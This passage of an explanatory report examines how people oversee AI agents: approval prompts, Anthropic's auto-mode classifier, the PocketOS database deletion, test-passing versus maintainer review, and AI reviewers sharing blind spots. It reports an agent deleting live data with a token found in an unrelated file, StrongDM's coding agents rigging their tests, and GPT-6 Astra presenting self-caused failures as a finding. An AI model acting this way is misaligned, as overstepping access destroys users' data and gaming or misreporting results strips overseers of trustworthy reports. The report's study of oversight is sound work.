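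People did even less in Anthropic's work on the logic problem 3-SAT. An internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm for it on 16 October, with no human input after it was given the problem. 3-SAT asks whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any such fraction.

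In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the model did the analysis, chose the approach and carried it out. People still supplied the question, an unusually good one. Impagliazzo and Paturi formulated the hypothesis in 1999, and other researchers then showed that the difficulty of many further problems depended on it, so anyone who gave the problem to a model could rely on decades of work establishing its importance. The same is true of minimum spanning trees and of the Fermat project, where people also designed the platform and occasionally told the agents what to prioritise.

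A biologist with 20 plausible explanations for an experimental result has to decide which are worth months in a laboratory. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

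Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. A longer list of ideas also makes selection more important. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and its list grows from 20 to 100, it must reject nine in ten instead of half. AI could help rank the ideas, so the backlog doesn't prove that people must make the extra judgements. The survey also relied on the scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can grow just because people write down ideas they would once have dismissed.

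### Does judgement move or disappear?

Many engineers describe these changes as a relocation of human judgement. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, describes repeatable systems in which agents process a queue of software tasks. He says judgement moves to the beginning of the work, where people decide on the product's purpose, design and required quality, and to the end, where they assess the evidence and risks and take responsibility for what customers receive. People can also intervene in between. In one system he describes, every incoming request gets one of four labels, and agents pick up only requests marked as ready, so a person can hold back work by giving it a different label.

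The cases support this description of *where* people decide. The engineers at OpenAI went from judging individual lines of code to judging rules, priorities and results. The users of Claude Code mostly decided what to do, and Khanna and his colleagues spent their effort on the finished proof. Osmani still has people review some code, especially where automatic checks are weak or a choice affects how easy the software will be to maintain.

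The total amount of human judgement can fall even when some of it "relocates". When a team turns a standard into an automatic rule, one decision replaces many. Before the rule about network requests, a reviewer might have judged a hundred cases. With the rule, somebody judges the rule once and then only the exceptions that people notice. Other decisions pass to the model. Nobody at Anthropic chose which approach to 3-SAT to try first, and no other human decision took the place of that choice.

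The total number of human decisions also depends on how many projects people start. Suppose a company runs ten projects a year with 1,000 human decisions in each, or 10,000 in total. If agents reduce this to 100 per project, the same ten projects need only 1,000. The company would have to run 100 projects a year to return to 10,000.

Some evidence suggests that *N* is growing. In an Anthropic study from December 2025, employees reported that 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks nobody would otherwise have done, such as building convenient but inessential tools. If the rest would have been done anyway, the number of tasks done with Claude rose by a factor of 1/0.73, or about 1.4. With that increase, the total number of decisions would fall if agents took over more than 27% of the decisions in an average task. At the time, most employees said they could fully delegate no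 more than a fifth of their work, but the study is now a year old.

Rising output per person suggests that people make fewer decisions for each piece of work. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimated how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, on 8.2% of the days studied in the second quarter of 2026, the changes credited to one person in a single day would have taken more than 24 hours. The share was 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.7% in the third.

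No engineer can make every detailed decision in more than 24 hours' worth of work in a single day, so agents or rules written earlier must have settled many of them. The estimates of hours are rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats the hours as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler.

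People can also stop exercising judgement at steps where the process still requires it. Lopopolo warns that approving a plan without reading it can commit an agent to bad instructions. He recommends either reviewing the plan carefully as a separate document or describing the task well enough that the agent doesn't need a plan. Osmani wants a system to stop producing changes when human review falls behind. Without such a limit, the company's records would show that a person had approved every change, even if nobody had time to think about it.

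### Why choosing problems is hard to measure

Whether models also take over the remaining decisions depends largely on how well they choose goals and problems. Most measurements of AI progress don't test this because they use tasks that somebody has already chosen. In an assessment published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's estimate also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

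Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

A choice of research problem can't be checked against a known correct answer. If a laboratory pursues one idea and gets a useful result after two years, nobody learns what the rejected ideas would have produced. A test can compare a model's choice with a senior researcher's, but the model will then score well for copying the researcher's mistakes and lose marks for noticing a neglected problem. Models already make worse choices within a long project when the consequences are distant, and the value of a research direction may take decades to become clear.

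Published successes are poor evidence of how well people choose problems for models, because they leave out the attempts that failed. If a company tries 200 famous problems and announces only the five that its model solves, readers see five excellent choices, although the company may not have been selective. When attempts take little enough time and money, trying everything can replace part of the judgement about which problems are promising. This works for mathematics when a computer can check the proofs, but much less well for drug trials or new products, where every attempt takes time and money and can harm people.

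A fairer test would give models and experienced researchers the same budget, let each choose a set of projects, and have the same agents carry out both sets. Several years later, judges who did not know who chose each project could compare the results. By then the models would be obsolete, and the judges would still have to agree on what made a result valuable.

Choosing which project to fund is partly a question of aims. A model might correctly predict that a faster checkout would raise a shop's sales by 3% and that better fraud checks would save 200 customers from losing money. If the shop can afford only one of these projects, more accurate predictions won't settle the choice, because it depends on how much the owners care about sales compared with protecting those customers.

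## Does it help to have a person approve an agent's actions?

At the online shop that charged customers twice, the agent has found 41 affected customers and proposes to refund them. Before carrying out the tool call, the scaffold shows a developer the order numbers and the total, with buttons to allow or refuse the refund. This is an approval prompt. It puts a human in the loop because the refund goes through only if the developer allows it.

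It makes sense to ask her because the shop can't easily get the money back, and because she may know something that isn't in any file. Perhaps a colleague has already given six of these customers vouchers as compensation.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people use such prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's tasks, and seven were extras that nobody had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of the extras and let 94% of the necessary actions through. Only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels, while 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some participants may have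 wanted the lounge pass, so approving an extra was not necessarily a mistake.

These were favourable conditions. The whole study took about 11 minutes, and each prompt described the action in plain language.

### Why people approve without looking

A coding agent can ask for approval hundreds of times in a session. If a developer spends 20 seconds on each of 200 prompts, she spends more than an hour reading them. She also learns from experience not to bother reading them. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, she can approve every prompt unread and be right 999 times out of 1,000.

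Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of plans that users reject, although a plan gives people more to disagree about. Users' settings are clearer evidence. By June 2026, half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

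*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may sometimes come from fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A scaffold that learned a user's preferences from past approvals could therefore misjudge what the user wants.

Even an attentive person may not have enough information to judge an action, since a command that runs a script does not show what the script will do. Of the 290 reports of trouble with agents and files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved such uninformative prompts and 80 involved automatic approval. Sometimes the missing information is outside the action itself, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes for tasks with many steps. For instance, copying a customer list into a folder is harmless unless the shop's website publishes everything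 in that folder.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem much less likely to approve its actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the others it was 67%, and a difference this small could be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without a close look than those who did not (70% against 43%). This link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and click through more prompts.

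The survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, but it found that developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to uncritically approve several of the riskier kinds of action, such as destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suspect that the changed lines give people something concrete to check.

### People against an automatic approver

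*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's answer, in which a second model does most of the approving. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without approval, because reading changes nothing and the project's version history can undo edits. For most other actions, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable. The classifier first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, and only the actions flagged there go through a slower check with a chain of thought. After a block, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings the user back in.

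To compare this with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The table, calculated from Anthropic's published totals, shows how the testers and auto mode judged the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
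| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. If either could have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue explains some of the misses. But it can't be the main explanation, since people missed five out of six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Yan's experiment also casts doubt on the idea that fewer prompts are enough. In one group, a model handled the actions it considered safe, and people saw ten prompts instead of 18. They stopped 54% of the extras, no more than the people who saw every prompt.

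Anthropic's test may make human approval look worse than it is. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. They were also not working on their own projects, so they lacked the private knowledge that is much of the reason for asking a person. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when it runs longer without interruption.

Auto mode performs less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases from its own staff's work in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change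 does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who used to skip all prompts. Anthropic concedes that it may be worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### From approving to interrupting

Many experienced users stop approving each step and watch the agent instead. This puts them on the loop, where the agent acts by itself and a person can step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions became more common too, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A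 turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. It may be right, but the numbers also fit other explanations. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The figures do not show how many mistakes went unnoticed.

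People interrupt mostly to correct the agent's course. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

### What older research on automation predicts

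Psychologists studied this kind of supervision long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about factories and power plants where computers ran the process and people watched. Designers automated what they could and left operators to monitor the system and take over when it failed. Even a motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Taking over requires more skill than routine work, yet operators lose that skill when the computer does the routine work.

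Approval prompts avoid part of the problem because the person has to respond. But people's attention still fades when they click the same button almost every time.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments to test whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was better by itself. Pairing helped when the person was the stronger partner and hurt when the AI was. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and did not test today's agents, so the averages may no longer hold.

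The pattern still fits Anthropic's test, where auto mode was much better than the testers, who added almost nothing. It also suggests that a person is worth asking about things they can judge better than a classifier. The developer in the shop may be worse at spotting a dangerous command but better at knowing which customers already have vouchers.

### Do people who delegate keep the skill to judge?

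A person can catch a bad action only if she understands the work, and delegating it may leave her with less practice. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. But the study covered a single short session of learning something new, so it did not test whether experts forget what they already know.

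Some evidence from medicine suggests that experts may do worse without AI after they start using it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at Polish hospitals performed without AI, before and after the hospitals introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed.

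People may also lose the habit of checking before they lose the ability. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) cites a study in which managers reviewed documents less carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had written them. Some developers try to protect their skills. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% said they work without an agent when they want to practise or understand a problem deeply. None of these studies followed people over several years of approving agents' actions, so the long-term effect is unknown.

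### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential did not work, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single deletion request. Nine seconds later, the live data was gone, and the backups seemed to be too.

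PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. Customers arrived to collect cars that had no reservation on record, and Crane spent the day helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Both Crane and Railway's chief executive say the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. ABC News, which published the report, asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment.

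Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that every token gave full access and that the backups were stored in the volume they were supposed to protect. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, though he admits that the set-up process steered users towards the broadest one. He adds that Railway also kept off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion only made these look unavailable. The two agree that the request took effect at once. The same deletion made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours.

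The table lists the safeguards that might have helped.

| Safeguard | In place? | Effect on this deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules in the agent's instructions | Yes | None, because no software enforced them |
| Token limited to the staging environment | No | Would have stopped it |
| Token limited to managing web domains, its intended use | No | Would have stopped it |
| Approval prompt showing the command | Unclear | Might have stopped it |
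| Confirmation that names the live database and that an agent cannot complete | No | Would probably have stopped it |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Only on the website | Would have left time to undo it |
| Separate backups | Yes, but PocketOS did not know | Did not stop it, but made recovery possible |
| A person watching | Yes | None |

The narrow tokens are the most dependable safeguards here because they do not rely on anyone's attention, but their limits have to match the job. If PocketOS had needed the token to manage its live system's domains, a token restricted to that system could still have deleted the live database unless it was also restricted to managing domains.

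An ordinary approval prompt would have been less certain to work. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. According to Aquino, the volume also had the same name in the staging and live systems, so a developer could easily have mistaken the request for a harmless clean-up. It is unclear whether Cursor displayed a prompt. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* claims that PocketOS had switched off approval for outside tools, but neither Crane nor Railway confirms this.

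Crane told Aquino that he was at his computer and watched it happen. Being able to interrupt didn't help, because it happened in a single request that took nine seconds.

He also published the agent's written explanation, which listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation so far. The Daily WTF suggests that the right question would also get it to confess to something it hadn't done.

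### Which remedy suits which mistake?

A scaffold can ask for approval less often by asking only before actions that are costly or hard to reverse. These seem to be rare. When Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls by its business customers' agents and other software built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a tiring reviewer less often can be safer. The catch rates from Anthropic's test illustrate this. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, five of them dangerous. If the scaffold asks about all 500 and the developer catches 5% of the dangerous ones, she stops 0.25 a day on average. If it asks about only 20, including four of the dangerous ones, and she catches 17%, she stops 0.68. At these rates, asking about fewer actions stops more dangerous ones as long as the scaffold asks about more than roughly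 30% of the dangerous actions (5 ÷ 17). Most dangerous actions still get through either way, so the prompts also have to become easier to judge.

One improvement would be to show the approver whether the action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes. The type of action isn't enough to determine this. At Railway, a deletion could be reversed if it was made on the website, but the same deletion took effect immediately when an agent requested it.

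**Deciding in advance.** Each person in a third group in Yan's experiment set rules before the assistant started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data. This group stopped about 40% of the extra actions, fewer than the group asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the extra actions they were prompted about. Yan suggests that they had stated a preference without committing to a decision. Firm rules did help, since "never" blocked 31 extra actions without a prompt. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison is imperfect.

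**Agents that ask when unsure.** Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and a person's knowledge is useful in making that kind of choice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. But this works only if the agent recognises that it is unsure, and the agent at PocketOS did not ask.

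Limits enforced by software, such as narrow credentials, spending caps and delayed deletion, work the same on the thousandth action as on the first. But someone has to foresee a danger to set a limit against it, and an agent can stay within every limit and still do more than its user intended. For example, an agent with permission to edit a whole project might rewrite ten files when the developer wanted one small fix.

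**Watching and interrupting** an agent suits mistakes that develop slowly, such as the edits to those ten files, because a developer can notice the second unwanted edit and stop the agent before the third. She needs to see clearly what the agent is doing, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited agents' actions. Watching is also tiring. Although 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the survey's ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding.

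In the shop, software can block any refund larger than the duplicate charge and any second refund for the same order. The developer then doesn't have to check 41 amounts and can use the approval prompt to consider information the software doesn't have, such as which customers have already received a voucher.

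## Can tests and AI reviewers replace human review of results?

People can approve an agent's actions in advance, but somebody still has to decide afterwards whether the result is correct and good enough to use. Few people can read everything that agents now produce, so teams leave more of the checking to tests and other models. How much they can hand over depends on how much of the work a machine can check.

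| Kind of work | What a machine can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | Every step | Whether the statement means what people intended, and whether it matters |
| Software | Behaviour that somebody wrote a test for | Missing requirements, and whether the code suits the rest of the program |
| Everyday errands | Facts and rules that somebody listed | Which of two conflicting records to trust, and what the request left out |
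| Professional work | Some criteria, if somebody writes them down | Whether a colleague would accept it |

### Proofs that software checks completely

In Lean, the language of the Fermat project, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the rules of logic. People who trust the kernel don't have to read the proof.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math applied this to one of the longest proofs in mathematics, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers, and the classification lists every one. According to Scientific American, the original proof takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100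 authors. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, produced a Lean version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, so the kernel's check was stricter than the human review of the articles. In 2024, a participant on a Lean community forum had called the job hopeless for people because of its length and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI.

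The kernel can't check whether the statement is the right one. In outline, the theorem reads:

```
for every group G:
    if G is finite and simple, then
        G is cyclic of prime order, or
        G is an alternating group, or
        G is a group of Lie type, or
        G is one of the 26 sporadic groups
```

These lines rely on definitions of every group on the list. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives an earlier Lean version of the statement, without a proof. It defines most of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the general families, by listing a few basic operations and the equations they satisfy.

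Some mistakes in such definitions would show up during the proof. If a wrong equation turned one sporadic group into a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean would accept no proof of it. But if the definition of "group of Lie type" accidentally covered every group, the theorem would be almost trivially true. Lean would accept a very short proof, and we would learn nothing about simple groups from it. Someone who knows the subject has to read the definitions to rule this out.

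Van Doorn's version also includes an axiom that lets the writer leave out any proof. This was reasonable because the aim was only to state the theorem, but the axiom makes Lean accept any statement, even a false one. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so a person can quickly check that a finished proof doesn't use an axiom like this.

How much people have to check therefore depends on the statement, not the length of the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people had to check a one-line goal about whole numbers instead of 13 million lines. The classification needs many more definitions, and in physics it can be hard to say what the right definition is. In November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about Yang-Mills theory, which describes forces between elementary particles (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce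 work*). Lean can establish that the steps are valid, but a physicist has to judge whether the formal definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind. Because OpenAI chose these reviewers, agreement from other physicists would be stronger evidence that the definitions are right.

Lean also can't show whether a theorem is worth proving. A program could produce thousands of correct theorems a day by adding pairs of large numbers.

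### Code that passes its tests

Tests check a program's behaviour only in the cases somebody thought of. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined how much tests miss. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes that five models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failures to find out whether the tests reject good work, which they rarely did.

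The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore used 68% as the human baseline and divided each model's approval rate by it. If maintainers would approve 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

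Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke existing parts of the program or did not fix the reported fault, and The Decoder stresses that these functional errors account for many of the rejections. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more fixes that did not work. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

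METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas the human developers had already revised their changes after review. In some ways the study favored the models, since METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automatic checks.

The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the software company Cognition, requires code that both works and meets the standards of a real project. On its hardest tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% in June 2026, compared with 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5, according to Anthropic's figures in Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. These results suggest rapid progress on the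 kind of work METR studied, but they don't measure how much test results still differ from maintainers' judgements. The tasks are also much harder than METR's, so a model may fail them for reasons unrelated to code quality.

### A software factory without code review

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can access which systems, has gone further than OpenAI's team, which made human review optional. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's technology chief, sets out two rules for its AI team: people must not write code, and people must not review it. The team began with three members in July 2025. McCarthy thinks it can work this way because, from late 2024, long runs by coding agents began to accumulate correct work instead of errors.

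StrongDM's coding agents at first cheated on their tests. An agent that has to pass a narrow test can write a function that always returns "true", and an agent that can edit the tests can change them to match its code. The team responded with what it calls scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from beginning to end. It often keeps them outside the code repository, where the agents can't see them. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares this to having an outside team test the product aggressively.

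A model then judges whether each run would satisfy the user. StrongDM's measure of success is a proportion:

```
satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed
```

Measuring the proportion of satisfactory runs makes sense for software that contains AI models, because the same request may produce different results. But the score can hide serious failures. If 990 of 1,000 runs are satisfactory, the score is 99%, whether the other ten produced clumsy messages or gave a former employee access to confidential files.

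To run so many scenarios, the team had agents build imitations of Slack, Google Docs, the login service Okta and three other products its software connects to. The agents worked from each service's public documentation. Simulated users then tried out the software on the copies thousands of times an hour. The team could also test failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

An imitation can contain the same mistake as the code it tests. Suppose an agent misreads Okta's documentation as saying that suspending a user also ends their open sessions. If it builds this mistake into both the imitation and StrongDM's product, every scenario will pass, but the product will fail with the real Okta. Jay Taylor, who built the imitations, reduced this risk by requiring them to work with each service's widely used client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to it.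 These libraries provide evidence that doesn't come from StrongDM's agents.

People still have a large role. StrongDM says people define what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter, and that they review the specification instead of the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that a company making security software now treats human code review as an obstacle rather than a safeguard. Aktagon's 2026 work of the same title adds that the agents building and inspecting the software rely on the same AI technology and may share blind spots.

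McCarthy gives no figures for faults that customers found, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how safe the results are. The approach is also expensive, as he recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer, or about $20,000 a month. Willison finds it far less interesting at that price.

### Errands and office work

On 24 November 2026, TechCrunch reported that even the best agents struggle with everyday life. Its source was *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on 100 tasks based on patterns in more than ten million requests to personal assistants. A typical task comes with 188 files, including emails, receipts and calendars, some out of date or contradictory. The December version covers 19 models in five scaffolds and 84,600 attempts. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for correctness and safety.

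GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, at 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9%. No combination of model and scaffold passed more than 65.3% when averaged over effort settings.

One task shows how much pass rates depend on the criteria. The user wants a restaurant that everyone can reach, afford and eat at. An old listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that a private party has booked it that evening. Another has a table free, but at a more distant branch. The agents chose the right place in 828 of 846 attempts (98%). However, only 26% of attempts passed, mostly because the agents didn't name every file that supported the recommendation, which the user had asked them to do. Someone who only wants dinner might not mind, but a user who wants to check the recommendation would have to search the files again.

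Omissions can matter more in other tasks. In one, 76% of attempts produced a plan that didn't account for picking up a child from school. In another, 40% failed a criterion about a suspicious freight payment. Overall, 11% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion still failed a safety criterion, so a reviewer who checked only for correctness would have approved those attempts.

Those criteria were written down, but colleagues in an office also rely on unwritten standards. Epoch AI tested models on this kind of work by trying to automate its own. In October it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*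 that the organisation would still have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check could confirm that the 22% was calculated correctly, but a reviewer had to realise that the token limit had caused the failures. In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

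*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leading models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. But Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

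Agents are also getting better at freelance work. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an agent's work with a paid professional's on projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. When the index first appeared, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. That rate has since risen rapidly with newer models and better scaffolds, according to Human Progress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation*.

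### Why an AI reviewer can miss the same mistake

An AI reviewer with a fresh context window can notice careless mistakes, since it doesn't start from the author's reasoning. But if the reviewer and author are the same model, they have the same weights, so a false belief about how a payment service works can lead one copy to write a faulty program and another to approve it.

Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to a program, and 100 are faulty. Half of the faults are random slips, and half come from a misunderstanding the model learned in training. A copy of the model catches 80% of the slips but none of the other faults. A weaker reviewer that was trained differently catches half of each kind.

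| Reviewers | Slips left | Misunderstandings left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| One copy of the author's model | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Two copies | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| One copy and the differently trained reviewer | 5 | 25 | 30 |

Adding more copies cannot bring the total below 50. In this example, the weaker reviewer is more useful than any number of copies because its errors are independent of the author's.

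The numbers are invented, but ShellBench provides some evidence that a model's failures repeat. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of passing, at least one of three would pass about 95% of the time (1 − 0.375³). The actual figure was 75%, so the model failed all three attempts on a quarter of the tasks. This shows that rerunning the same agent often won't reveal a mistake, but it doesn't prove that a second copy would approve the failed work, because some tasks are harder than others.

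GPT-6.1 Sol, the AI judge that graded 90 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, was also one of the models tested, and came third. People graded a sample of the same criteria without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with 90% of them. By their grading, it wrongly failed 16 of the 202 criteria that the agents had met and wrongly passed 12 of the 76 that they had not. Its verdicts are useful, but the overall agreement rate can't rule out that it was more lenient with work that resembled its own.

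Using a differently trained model as the reviewer can help because models have different weaknesses. In METR's study, for instance, GPT-5 wrote worse code than the Claude models. The benefit is limited because companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a common misconception may appear in all of them. Adjusting the reviewer can also help. Anthropic's evaluator became reasonably strict only after an engineer repeatedly compared its verdicts with his own.

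Evidence from outside the models is often more valuable than another model's opinion. A reviewer that runs the program may see it crash, even if both the author and the reviewer believed the code would work. The client libraries that StrongDM used provide a similar check, because an imitation of Okta that gets a basic function wrong will probably fail to work with them.

### How far human review can shrink

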